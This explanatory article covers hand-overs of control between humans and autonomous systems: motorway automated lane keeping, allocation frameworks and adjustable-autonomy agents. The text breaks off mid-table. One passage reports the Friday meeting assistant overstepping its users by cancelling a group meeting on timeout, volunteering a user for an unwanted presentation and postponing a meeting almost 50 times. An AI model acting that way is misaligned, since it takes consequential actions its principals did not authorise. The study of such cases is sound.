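# Switching control between humans and autonomous machines: performance, consequences and stability

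## What is a switch of control between a human and a machine?

Many machines can do a task alone some of the time and need a person for the rest. Airline pilots leave most of the cruise to the autopilot, drivers let some cars steer themselves on the motorway, and a remote operator steps in when a delivery robot gets stuck. Human-autonomy integration is the design of how a person and an autonomous machine divide, share and exchange such a task. A hand-over is any transfer of control between the two, in either direction. A takeover is a hand-over in which the human takes control from the machine.

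Most of what follows uses one example. A car is travelling along a motorway at 130 km/h, steering and braking by itself, while its driver watches a film on the dashboard screen. Roadworks close a lane ahead. The car cannot drive itself through them, so it signals the driver to take over.

Cars of this kind exist. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describes a system that drives in place of the driver on motorway-type roads. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving such systems. Its original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

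### The steps of a hand-over

A hand-over has six steps: trigger, request, acceptance, transfer of authority, stabilisation and confirmation. The regulation doesn't use these names, but its rules closely match the steps.

Under the United Nations rules, a hand-over to the driver can be triggered by a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned event, a fault, or a driver who unbuckles or leaves the seat. The regulation lists road construction as an example of an unplanned event, though roadworks already on the car's map when the driver switches the system on would fit the definition of a planned one. For a planned event, the car must issue the request early enough that it could still stop in time if the driver never responded. It normally has to wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins that stop, and it should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At a steady 130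 km/h, it covers about 360 metres while waiting and another 160 while braking, so the request has to come more than 500 metres before the roadworks.

When the car detects unplanned roadworks, it must immediately prompt the driver to take over. The minimum forward detection range at 130 km/h is 150 metres, which the car covers in about four seconds. That is too little time for a driver who is watching a film to take over, so the system must keep driving during the prompt and be able to stop behind a blocked lane by itself.

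**Request.** The car shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel and adds a sound or a vibration. The film stops at once. The warning escalates within four seconds, and from then on it must include a vibration or another signal the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still.

To accept control, the driver takes hold of the wheel, and the system checks that the driver is attentive. The driver counts as attentive when looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head towards the driving task. A driver can also accept by steering firmly, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel.

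When authority transfers to the driver, the system switches off. The car must not drop into a lesser automatic mode that keeps steering or holding the speed, because the driver could then be unsure how much of the driving they had to do.

During **stabilisation**, the driver has control but may not yet be driving well. A steering aid may fade out gradually, and emergency braking and stability control remain available throughout. The section *How quickly and how well can a person take control back?* covers experiments on how long people take to settle.

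The system confirms the transfer by turning off the light that marked it as active, and by making a sound if the request had none. This signal comes at the moment of transfer, before the driver has settled, so it shows the driver who has authority but is not evidence that the driver is coping.

### Who starts it, and which way control goes

The six steps look different when the driver starts the hand-over, or when control goes to the machine.

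| Step | Machine asks driver to take over | Driver takes over unasked (an override) | Driver hands control to machine | Machine takes control from driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Roadworks, a fault, an absent driver | The driver's wish, or a fault the driver notices | The driver's wish, illness or overload | An imminent collision |
| Request | Light with sound or vibration | None | Press of a dedicated control | Usually none |
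| Acceptance | Hands on wheel, eyes on road | System checks force and duration of the steering | System checks its own state, the driver and the road | None |
| Transfer | System switches off | System switches off | System switches on | System brakes or steers |
| Stabilisation | Driver rebuilds awareness | Driver is usually ready | System settles the car in its lane | System acts until the danger passes |
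| Confirmation | Active light goes out | Active light goes out, with a sound | Active light comes on, or a display shows the refusal | Light or sound, depending on the car |

*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) sorts transitions by who starts them, who ends up in control, and whether they are optional or mandatory. It counts six types rather than eight, since it treats every transition that the machine starts as mandatory because software follows rules and has no preferences.

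According to Lu and colleagues, a switch is dangerous when one party starts it and the other ends up in control, because the party receiving control may not be ready. In the roadworks case, the machine starts the switch and the driver has to take over. The same problem arises when a driver hands over to a machine that cannot cope with, say, snow. A driver who takes the wheel unasked is usually prepared, having started the switch. They consider optional switches less critical, since both parties can usually drive at the time.

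An override can be hazardous if the driver knocks the wheel by accident or takes control when the machine is the better driver, as in a tightly spaced high-speed convoy. The United Nations rules therefore set thresholds for the force and duration of the driver's input. A driver who presses the brake without holding the wheel can slow the car, but the system stays on and issues a takeover request.

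The motorway system accepts control only if it detects, among other things, a belted and available driver, a suitable road, working data storage and no relevant fault. If any condition fails, the system declines and displays the refusal. The driver has no equivalent way to decline a request to take control, except by not responding.

For the last column of the table, Lu and colleagues recommend that a machine act without consent only where the person would otherwise get hurt. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from the office of the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, takes a similar position. It would let the machine take over from an airman in limited cases, such as when time is very short or loss of life is imminent.

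Designers can also change where the switch happens. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers cars that park themselves, allows normal activation and deactivation only in a parking space or a designated transition area. The system stops the car, keeps it stationary and remains active until deactivation is complete, so the driver has very little to stabilise when taking over.

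### Trading, sharing and supervising

The motorway car and its driver use traded control, in which only one party controls a function at a time. In shared control, human and machine inputs act on the same function at the same time. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) traces the distinction to a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank.

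Lu and colleagues draw it as a diagram of switches and weights. For steering, the diagram amounts to:

steering command = (Sd × Kd × driver's input) + (Sa × Ka × machine's input)

Each S is a switch, either 0 or 1, and each K is a weight. In traded control, exactly one switch is on. In shared control, both are on, and the weights determine how much each input counts. If both are off, nobody is steering. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen but don't count it as a driving state, because neither the human nor the machine is performing the task. A second equation of the same form covers speed.

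Because steering and speed are separate functions, a driver can share control of one with the car while trading control of the other. This happens when the driver feels guiding forces on the steering wheel, which is shared control, while cruise control keeps the distance to the car in front, which is traded control. A car can also use the two arrangements one after the other. The motorway car trades control at the roadworks and then, if the fading steering aid is on, briefly shares it.

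De Winter and colleagues object to the common use of "shared control" for any imperfect machine with a person nearby. A warning system does not qualify, because the person still takes all the actions. Neither does the computer that keeps an unstable military aircraft in the air, because the pilot could not do this alone.

During the machine's turn, a person may exercise supervisory control, monitoring the machine from time to time and adjusting it while it runs the process. For example, a driver supervises a car that is steering itself by watching the road, but not while watching a film.

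### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of perceiving, acting and perceiving the result. A person in the loop does at least part of the controlling. A person on the loop supervises the machine's control and can step in. A person out of the loop has not been controlling or following the task and must rebuild awareness before acting. Usage varies, and de Winter and colleagues describe even a supervisor as outside the direct control loop.

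Lu and colleagues use a number, alpha, to describe how closely a driver monitors the road, from 0 (asleep, for instance) to 1 (fully aware). When the car does all the steering and braking, a driver with an alpha of 1 is on the loop and a driver with an alpha of 0 is out of it, with many positions in between. United Nations rules limit how inattentive the driver may become by requiring the system to keep detecting signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If those signs lapse, the system must warn the driver and, within 15 seconds, ask them to take over.

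The driver has to rebuild situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Mica Endsley, the engineer who later signed the Air Force report as chief scientist, defined these three parts. At the roadworks, the driver has to see the cones, understand that the lane is closing, and foresee that the lorry alongside will not make room. Checking the driver's gaze direction can establish that they are looking at the cones, but gives little evidence that they understand the situation or foresee what will happen.

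Drivers also need to know which mode the machine is in. A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the present one, such as letting go of the wheel because you believe the system is still steering. Automation can lower drivers' awareness, but de Winter and colleagues point to studies in which drivers with a reason to stay attentive were more aware with automation than without it, probably because they had attention to spare.

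### Levels of automation

Systems are commonly described by their level of automation. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report set out ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that decides and acts alone. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the idea by splitting a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision, each of which can have its own level. A car might detect and interpret roadworks automatically but leave the decision and the steering to the driver. The car industry uses a different scale, published by SAE, an engineering standards body. At Level 3 on that scale, the car drives but may prompt the driver to take over.

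Lu and colleagues object that the car scales describe what the driver and the system should be doing, not what they are doing. Two drivers can use the same system at the same level while only one watches the road, so they are in very different states when a takeover request comes. The scales also rest on the assumption that control is traded, so they don't cover shared control.

A single number on a scale of automation also leaves out how the human and machine depend on each other during a switch. In the motorway system, the machine can hand over control only when the driver's belt, hands and gaze are in position. Until then, the driver relies on it to hold the lane, clear the windscreen and switch on the lights. The hand-over fails if any of these conditions is not met.

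### When performance and consequence disagree

Two kinds of constraint limit who may hold control. A performance constraint sets how well the task must be done, while a consequence constraint limits the harm, or the probability of harm, that may result from an allocation of control. The United Nations rules contain both. They require the system to be free of unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users and, in situations without a specific test, to minimise the risks at least as well as a competent and careful human driver would.

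The controller that makes fewer errors can still carry the higher risk of serious injury. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine driving a car makes an error on one in 1,000 trips through roadworks, and an alert driver on one in 100. On error rate alone, the machine should drive. But suppose also that half the machine's errors take the car into the closed lane and seriously injure a worker, while the driver mostly clips cones and seriously injures somebody in one error out of 1,000. The chance of serious injury per trip is then 1 in 2,000 with the machine and 1 in 100,000 with the driver. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would rule out the machine, though it makes a tenth as many errors.

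The figures apply to an alert driver. In the first second after the request, the driver who was watching the film may fail both tests, and the machine remains the better choice until that changes. The consequence constraint does not always favour the human. For example, the motorway system may weaken or suppress a driver's steering, braking or acceleration if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

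Sometimes the machine cannot handle the roadworks and the driver does not respond. The remaining option is for the machine to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which is a safe state such as a controlled stop. The terminology is shifting. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One proposed amendment to the draft, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

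Either adjective is more accurate than "safe", since a car standing in a motorway lane is a hazard. Under the United Nations rules, the car must stop where it reduces risk most in the circumstances, and a system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the car may not move again without manual input, so the hand-over that failed at speed must still take place at a standstill.

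## How do frameworks judge who should have control?

Before dividing a task between a person and a machine, a designer has to decide whether the person should take part at all. Nothwang, McCourt, Robinson, Burden and Curtis raised that question in the title of a 2016 paper, *The Human Should be Part of the Control Loop?* Robinson, from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, presented it that August in a session called "Avoiding Skynet", according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Resilience Week 2016 Program*. *Provably-safe interventions for Human-Cyber-Physical Systems (HCPS)*, by Burden, Roth and colleagues, later cited the paper alongside the statement that legal, ethical and political concerns ensure people will stay in the loop.

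Such concerns apply regardless of the person's skill. A court may need to hold somebody responsible for a crash even if the machine drives better than any human. But these concerns don't determine which parts of the task the person should control, or when. For example, a law may require a driver in the seat without specifying who should steer through roadworks. Frameworks for making that decision combine performance and consequences in different ways.

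### Choosing a level of automation

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split tasks into four stages and proposed a procedure for choosing how far to automate each one. The designer picks a provisional level and asks whether it might overload the person, reduce their situation awareness, lead them to stop checking the machine, or let their skills fade. If so, the designer changes the level and asks again. After that, they weigh how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be.

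For the motorway car, a designer might begin by automating all four stages. This reduces the driver's workload, but also their awareness, because they can watch a film. The designer could respond by automating less, or by giving a longer warning before each takeover. The car's reliability affects both how much the driver needs to watch and how much they do watch. If it fails on one trip in 50, the driver needs to be watchful, and the frequent failures keep them watchful. If it fails on one trip in 50,000, the driver learns that watching is pointless, and is least ready when a failure comes.

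Parasuraman and his co-authors defined the risk of a decision as the probability of an error multiplied by the severity of its consequences. They advised designers to reserve high levels of decision automation for low-risk situations. When the risk is high, the machine can still gather and analyse information, but a person should decide unless they would have no time to respond.

A designer can use the procedure as a checklist, but it doesn't quantify how well a particular person and machine will perform together. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models of this kind can. They write that over twenty years of realistic simulator studies, in which people ran complex industrial processes with automation, human factors models were of little use in predicting performance. The analysis they cited was still in preparation.

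### Comparing expected costs

A simple way to compare the parties is to multiply each one's probability of error by the average harm its errors cause. Suppose either the car or its driver could steer through the roadworks. Using invented figures, the car makes an error in 1% of cases, with an average harm of 100, and the driver makes one in 3% of cases, with an average harm of 10. Harm can be measured in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

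| Who steers | Probability of error | Cost of an error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1% | 100 | 1.0 |
| Prepared driver | 3% | 10 | 0.3 |
| Driver after a rushed takeover | 12% | 10 | 1.2 |

The prepared driver should have control, despite making three times as many errors as the car. The driver's expected cost equals the car's at a driver error rate of 10%, so if a rushed takeover raises that rate to 12%, the car should keep control. A designer who measured drivers only while they were already driving would use the 3% figure and wrongly give control to the rushed driver. The section *When is a switch worth its cost, and who should start it?* covers rules that include the cost of the switch itself.

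Also in 2000, Sheridan and Parasuraman worked out the comparison for one kind of task, detecting failures. A detector can go wrong by missing a real failure or by raising a false alarm, and the two errors rarely cost the same. Leaving aside the benefits of correct decisions, which they also included, the formula for each party is:

expected cost = (p × m × Cm) + ((1 − p) × f × Cf)

Here p is the probability that a failure is present, m is the party's miss rate, f is its false alarm rate, and Cm and Cf are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. Only m and f depend on which party is watching.

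Who should have control can depend on the probability of failure, even if neither party's ability changes. Suppose a driver misses 10% of brake faults and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of healthy trips, while a machine misses 1% and raises a false alarm on 2%. Suppose also that a miss does 1,000 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. If a fault occurs on one trip in 1,000, the expected harm per trip is about 0.10 with the driver and 0.03 with the machine, so the machine should monitor the brakes. If a fault occurs on one trip in 100,000, the expected harm falls to 0.002 with the driver but only to 0.02 with the machine, because nearly all of the machine's expected harm now comes from false alarms. The driver becomes the better choice once faults are rarer than about one trip in 4,700.

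Software can also repeat the comparison at every moment. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) describes an assistant that replaces a pilot's input only when its own action has the higher expected value whatever the pilot's goal may be. Eight people tried it in Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft. With the assistant, they landed at the goal 91.7% of the time, significantly more often than when they flew alone or with a copilot that was always active. The always-active copilot kept crashes down to 3.6% but reduced the pilots' autonomy.

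The result supports selective intervention, but the test was small, with only eight people playing a game. The game also has a score, from which software can learn the value of each action. Motorway driving has no such score, so someone has to decide how much weight to give scraped paint, a delayed journey and the death of a road worker before software can compare actions.

### Weighting catastrophe or capping it

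A low average cost does not rule out rare but catastrophic errors. In the roadworks example, the car's errors cost 100 on average. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 errors are clipped cones at a cost of 10 each, and the other is a fatal crash at a cost of 90,010. Suppose also that the rushed driver, who makes errors far more often, only ever clips cones. The car's average is still 100, so it still has a lower expected cost than the driver, but each time it steers through roadworks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that somebody dies.

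When control is assigned by expected cost, the choice depends on the cost given to a fatal crash. The car should steer if that cost is 90,010, but the driver should steer if it is above 110,010, because the car's expected cost then exceeds 1.2. Two designers could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same accident statistics if one sets the cost of a death 22% higher than the other.

A cap removes the need for a price. The designer sets the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe, excludes any controller that exceeds it, and picks the one with the lowest expected cost from those that remain:

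minimise expected cost, subject to P(catastrophe) ≤ limit

If the limit on the risk of death is 1 in 1,000,000 per trip through roadworks, the car exceeds it and the driver takes over, even though the driver clips cones. Society accepts more minor damage on average in exchange for avoiding the deaths. The designer makes a moral judgement about whether that exchange is good when choosing the limit. Regulators and the public can see this judgement more easily in a limit than in an average.

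Caps also cause problems, because they can rule out every option. If the driver fell asleep during the film, both controllers might exceed the limit, and the car would have to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The designer has to hold that stop to the same limit, and if every option exceeds it, it is sensible to choose the least dangerous one.

A low limit is also hard to verify. A tester needs about three million trips through roadworks without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that such crashes happen on fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 of these trips. A few thousand trips are enough to measure an error rate of 1%. The evidence on performance is therefore usually much better than the evidence on consequences, but the decision about who should have control may depend on the evidence on consequences.

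### Weighting information by its quality

The comparisons so far treat each party's error rate as known and steady, but people's error rates change with fatigue and attention, sometimes within minutes. Researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory built a framework around that variability. In the laboratory's release *New study challenges long-accepted views on human-autonomy interaction* (2017), researcher Amar Marathe said that most earlier frameworks kept humans in a central role but neglected how much their performance varies. He noted that designers often treat a person as the failsafe for a weak machine, although even skilled people sometimes make errors.

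*The Privileged Sensing Framework* (2018) proposes treating the human as "a special class of sensor" instead of the final authority on every command. The system would "privilege" information, giving special rights to the human or the machine as conditions change. These privileges depend on each party's characteristics, the task's context and the performance goals.

Suppose that a driver sees a concrete block on the road and the car's software classifies it as a cardboard box. Boxes and blocks are equally common, and the driver and software make mistakes independently. An alert driver is right 95% of the time and the software 90%. When they disagree, the odds that the driver is right are 0.95 × 0.10 to 0.05 × 0.90, a probability of 68%. If tiredness lowers the driver's accuracy to 80%, that probability falls to 31%, and the software is more likely to be right. These figures are illustrative,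 but a fixed rule that "the human always wins" would ignore information about how accurate each one is.

Weighting by quality also has limits. Low sun can dazzle a driver and a camera at once, so their mistakes may not be independent. A 31% chance that the object is concrete is ample reason to brake, even though the software is probably right that it is cardboard. To choose an action, the system has to consider how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

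In simulation experiments, the framework increased both accuracy and throughput, the amount of work the human and machine completed together. *The Privileged Sensing Framework* presents these simulations as a proof of concept. Marathe also mentioned further studies of driving, target detection and command and control, and planned more tests in experimental systems. The simulated gains show that the method works when the system has usable estimates of each party's quality, but it is harder to estimate a tired driver's accuracy from the outside on a real road.

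The framework also leaves a tension over authority. The release describes the human as a "primary, critical and central authority", yet the system may detect and mitigate human decisions that would lead to catastrophe. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which human decisions the machine may block.

### Ranking rules by criticality

A designer can rank rules by importance and have the system act on the first one that applies, instead of computing weights. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to a robot whose remote operator and software can each take control at any time.

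They started from an earlier controller, EMICS, which gives control to whichever party is currently doing better. It compares the robot's motion with the motion an expert planner would choose to reach the goal, and switches when the gap grows large. This is almost a pure performance test. It also assumes that the party receiving control is willing to take it and able to correct the problem.

The test gives the wrong result when an operator leaves the planned route to inspect something. The controller counts the detour as poor driving and hands control to the software. The operator takes control back, the controller switches it again, and the two keep overriding each other.

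Panagopoulos and colleagues added information about the operator. A webcam tracks the operator's head to detect whether they are paying attention to the screen, and an algorithm uses the robot's distance and angle to possible goals to infer where the operator means to go. The researchers then ranked the rules by criticality, meaning how bad the effect would be if the part of the task each rule covers went wrong.

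| Rank | Situation | Controller's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator unavailable, software driving | No change |
| 2 | Operator unavailable but driving, robot moving | Switch to software |
| 3 | Operator unavailable but driving, not exploring | Switch to software |
| 4 | Operator driving and exploring | No change |
| 5 | Motion error small or medium | No change |
| 6 | Motion error large, robot not reversing | Switch |
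| 7 | Motion error large, robot reversing | No change |

The controller compares performance only at the fifth rule, after checking that no one is driving without looking and that it isn't interrupting useful work. Ranking the rules this way doesn't require a number for how bad a collision is, but it means the controller can't trade one rule off against another. For example, the first rule leaves the software in charge whenever the operator is looking away, even if the robot is driving badly.

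Thirteen people used both controllers in a simulated disaster site while solving puzzles that raised their workload. With the ranked rules, collisions fell from an average of 1.23 per run to 0.23, and the number of participants with no collisions rose from five to ten. Conflicts over control, as counted by the experimenters, fell from 9.92 per run to 4.77, and the participants' own reports showed a similar drop. Total switches fell from about 28 to 16, or from one every 10 seconds to one every 17. Completion time and overall workload did not change significantly.

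The paper reports a p-value of 0.23 for collisions but calls the difference significant. The test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.023, so the paper probably omitted a zero. The cause of the improvement is more uncertain. The new controller had both ranked rules and information about the operator, while EMICS had neither, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of ranking the rules from the benefit of knowing that the operator is looking at the screen. The participants were mostly young non-experts in a simulator, and Panagopoulos and colleagues recommend testing trained operators next.

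### Matching oversight to the function

The frameworks for cars and robots cover moment-to-moment choices about which of two parties should have control. For a power grid or a hospital, a designer may have to choose a standing arrangement for each of many functions. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes four such arrangements for critical infrastructure, particularly where robots do some of the work. It uses "in the loop" more narrowly than usual, to mean that a person must approve an action before it happens.

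| Arrangement | The human's part | Functions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine operation | Balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds |
| On the loop | Supervises, and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance and steady running |
| In the loop | Approves each important action beforehand | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| In command | Sets goals, safety limits and the points at which control passes upwards | Crises and disaster recovery |

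Who should have control depends on factors such as the complexity of the task, the risk, the consequences of an error, the time available and the operator's mental load. One organisation may use several arrangements at once or switch between them. For robots that inspect power lines and pipelines, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend people on or in the loop, with a person in command during large outages. In hospitals, a person approves actions by default. Signals take too long to reach space robots, so these can run automatically or under supervision, while people still make the strategic choices about the mission.

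Severe consequences are not always a reason for more human control. A cascading power failure can black out a region, yet Sharma and Pursiainen assign its prevention to the machine because the failure develops faster than people can act. In terms of expected cost, a person who cannot respond in time has an error rate near 100%. Sharma and Pursiainen require designers to assure safety through built-in limits and fallbacks, so people apply their judgement during design instead of at the moment of action.

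Aerospace engineers also use time to judge who should have control. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) places a human in the loop for decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. It places a human on the loop for faster decisions that don't need individual approval, and out of the loop for vehicles that can't communicate regularly.

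Uncertainty, by contrast, favors human control. In remarks published by the National Academies, the engineer Missy Cummings said that routine, well-defined tasks can be fully automated, with people called in when something breaks, but that humans must be in the loop when uncertainty is likely. Image-recognition software is brittle, she said, because changing a single pixel can make it mistake one object for another. Sharma and Pursiainen also keep people in command for unexpected events, but they add that stress and information overload degrade human decisions in a crisis. Surprises are therefore a reason to distrust both the machine and a hurried human.

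The mapping is a reasoned proposal, and Sharma and Pursiainen did not test whether organisations that follow it have fewer or milder failures. It also gives little guidance for cases where the criteria conflict, such as an unfamiliar emergency that leaves two seconds to respond. For those cases, a designer still needs the kind of comparison that the expected-cost and capping methods provide.

### Why comparing strengths is not enough

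Most of these frameworks draw on the old idea that each party should do what it does better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues compiled a well-known list of human and machine strengths for air traffic control. Engineers later nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The Army laboratory's release similarly describes humans as quick to adapt and machines as quick to process data.

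Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn legislators of a "MABA-MABA trap". Policymakers who worry about a weakness in an algorithm add a human who is supposed to be strong where it is weak, and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. They cite a count of more than forty government policies in the United States that require some kind of human involvement. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that a human-machine system is "more than the sum of [its] parts" and has problems that neither party has alone. Sidney Dekker and David Woods made the related point in 2002 that automating part of a job changes the work people still do, rather than simply reducing it.

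In experiments on hand control, Burden and his colleagues had people use a simple input device to make a cursor follow a set path. The researchers varied the path and added disturbances, which let them separate the movements people planned in advance from the corrections they made afterwards. They found that people learn an approximate inverse of the machine. For example, if the cursor moves twice as far as the hand, a practised user learns to move the hand half as far as the cursor needs to go.

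Suppose an assistance feature switches on and the cursor now moves three centimetres for every centimetre the user moves. The half-centimetre movement the user has practised to move the cursor one centimetre now moves it one and a half, so they overshoot by 50% until they relearn. The machine may be better on its own and the user excellent on the old settings, but together they are temporarily worse. This is why Burden and colleagues argue that any intervention alters the loop between sensing and moving, and that safe intervention needs tested models that predict the person's response. Another version of their slides, *Provably safe Interventions for Human Cyber Physical Systems HCPS* by Burden, Roth and colleagues, adds a slower change, in which drivers come to rely too much on their cars' safety features.

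Combining people and machines can also have benefits that a list of their strengths would not show. In *Beyond Task Performance* (2025), an experiment on people working with a robot, errors fell with each increase in automation. But participants felt more in control with some automation than with full manual control, and a moderate level gave the best experience overall. A designer who counted only errors would choose the highest level, and might lose some of the engagement that the person needs to take over.

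The objection is strong against any method that measures each party alone and then adds up the results. It is weaker against expected-cost comparisons, provided the designer measures the error rates under the arrangement being judged. The 12% in the roadworks example is such a rate, since it describes a driver who has just been watching a film because the car was driving.

Measured this way, the error rate depends partly on the allocation it is used to justify. As the car drives for longer, the driver becomes less practised and less attentive and makes more errors, which strengthens the case for leaving the car in charge. Comparisons that each cover a single day can justify every step of this process without anyone having chosen where it ends. To avoid this, a designer would have to compare different ways of dividing control over months, including one in which the driver regularly drives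 to stay competent.

A person may also be included for reasons other than reducing errors. Crootof and colleagues list other roles, including taking responsibility for the outcome and protecting the dignity of those affected. They advise regulators to decide which role a person should fill and then regulate the whole system so that the person can fill it. For example, a driver who is responsible for the car but gets two seconds' notice of roadworks can do almost nothing to prevent a crash, even though they can be blamed for it.

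## When is a switch worth its cost, and who should start it?

In the roadworks example, the driver made errors in 3% of cases when prepared and in 12% after a rushed takeover. The extra errors are part of the switching cost, which is the time, attention, error and risk that a hand-over itself adds. Even if the driver steers through roadworks better than the car, a takeover makes sense only when the improvement outweighs that cost.

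The length of the driver's turn matters as much as their skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car could get through the roadworks alone, but the driver would prevent 0.1 units of harm for every second at the wheel. If taking over adds 3 units of harm and handing back adds 2, the driver has to keep control for 50 seconds to offset the harm from the two switches. At 80 km/h, the car should keep driving through 600 metres of roadworks, which take 27 seconds, but the driver should take over for five kilometres, which take almost four minutes.

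This sum assumes that the driver responds at once. In practice, the driver may not respond, so the machine has to decide how long to wait and what to do in the meantime.

### Asking, waiting and buying time

Early software that shared decisions with people usually made one choice, either to ask the person and wait or to decide alone. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe built an office assistant that way, and describe what went wrong in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011; first published in a journal in 2002). Each member of their research group had a copy of the program, called Friday, which helped to manage meetings. If a user was running late, Friday could postpone the meeting, cancel it or announce that the user would still attend. The user usually knew best, but might not answer while colleagues waited in the meeting room.

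The first version of Friday learned from users' past choices when to ask them. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues wasted time waiting for an answer that never came. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted by itself. This helped, but one copy cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit expired, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because the rule it had learned for postponing did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

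A fixed limit works badly because response times vary widely. Users took five minutes on average to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If replies arrive at a steady average rate, as the researchers assumed, a five-minute limit catches 63% of replies from people at their desks but only 8% from people on handhelds. For handheld users, Friday would nearly always decide alone, however important the meeting.

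Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that each pass the decision to somebody or change the arrangements to buy time. In their notation, H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide". A longer strategy might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again and then decide. The software plans the whole sequence in advance because the value of asking depends on what it can do if nobody answers. For example, an expert who is often unreachable may be worth asking only if the software can take the decision back.

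The motorway car follows a strategy of this kind. It signals the driver to take over, normally waits at least 10 seconds, and then begins to stop. It could also gain time by slowing down early, since covering 360 metres takes 10 seconds at 130 km/h and 16 seconds at 80 km/h. But a slow car on a motorway is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

Scerri and colleagues compare strategies using the quality of each party's decisions, the chance of a reply at each moment, the cost of waiting, and the cost and effect of gaining more time. A decision is worth its quality minus the cost of waiting until it is made. A strategy's value is this amount averaged over all the times a reply might come, including the possibility that none does.

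A simplified version of their model gives a rule for when to stop waiting. Waiting one more minute brings some chance of a better decision but also adds to the waiting cost. The machine should keep waiting while:

r × (Qh − Qa) > w

Here r is the chance that the human replies in the next minute, Qh and Qa are the values of the human's and the machine's decisions, and w is the cost of waiting that minute. Suppose the human's decision is worth 10 units more than the machine's, and w starts at zero and grows by 0.1 units every minute. For a user at a desk, r is about 0.2, so the machine should wait until w reaches 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, which happens after 20 minutes. For a user on a handheld device, r is about 1/60, so the machine should stop waiting after 100 seconds.

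The slower a person usually is to reply, the sooner the machine should stop waiting for them. It should wait longer when the stakes are higher. If the human's decision is worth 100 units more, the limit for the handheld rises to about 17 minutes.

If w and r never change, the comparison doesn't either, so the machine should either wait as long as it takes or not ask at all. Scerri and colleagues likewise find that the machine should leave control with the user indefinitely if costs do not accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant. For a car approaching roadworks, however, the cost of waiting is almost zero until the car reaches the last point at which it can brake comfortably, and then rises steeply.

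Delaying a decision to wait for a reply is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate. Somebody who is very unlikely to answer will probably not do so in the extra time, and somebody who is very likely to answer would have done so soon anyway. The right number of delays also depends on the task. Each postponement of a meeting annoys people more than the one before, so the improved Friday could postpone a meeting no more than three times. In the researchers' experiments, the software acted alone more often when postponing was very disruptive or hardly disruptive at all, and consulted people more in between. A likely reason is that it made the less disruptive postponements itself, and that waiting for an answer would have done too much harm when postponing was very disruptive.

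Friday found its strategies with a Markov decision process, a method that calculates the best action in every possible situation, taking into account what might follow. A single meeting had 2,800 possible situations. Users could also add absolute rules, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime or never acting alone in the five minutes before a meeting. These rules work like the caps in the previous section.

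Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays itself. Scerri and colleagues report that its decisions were consistently sensible. The users included the researchers, so this is better evidence that the method works over months of daily use than that outsiders would be happy with it.

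### When an override is worth attempting

Friday's users could fail to answer a request. A person who tries to take control unasked can also fail, for instance by hesitating or reacting too late. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes this possibility in a framework called Flip-Team.

In their model, the machine has control and the human supervises. The machine can keep control, the human can override it, or the two can agree on a hand-over. Let D be the amount that human control is expected to save from now on, h the human's switching cost, a the machine's switching cost, and p the chance that an override succeeds. The human incurs h for attempting an override, even if it fails.

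| Choice | Switching cost | Expected saving | Change in expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine keeps control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
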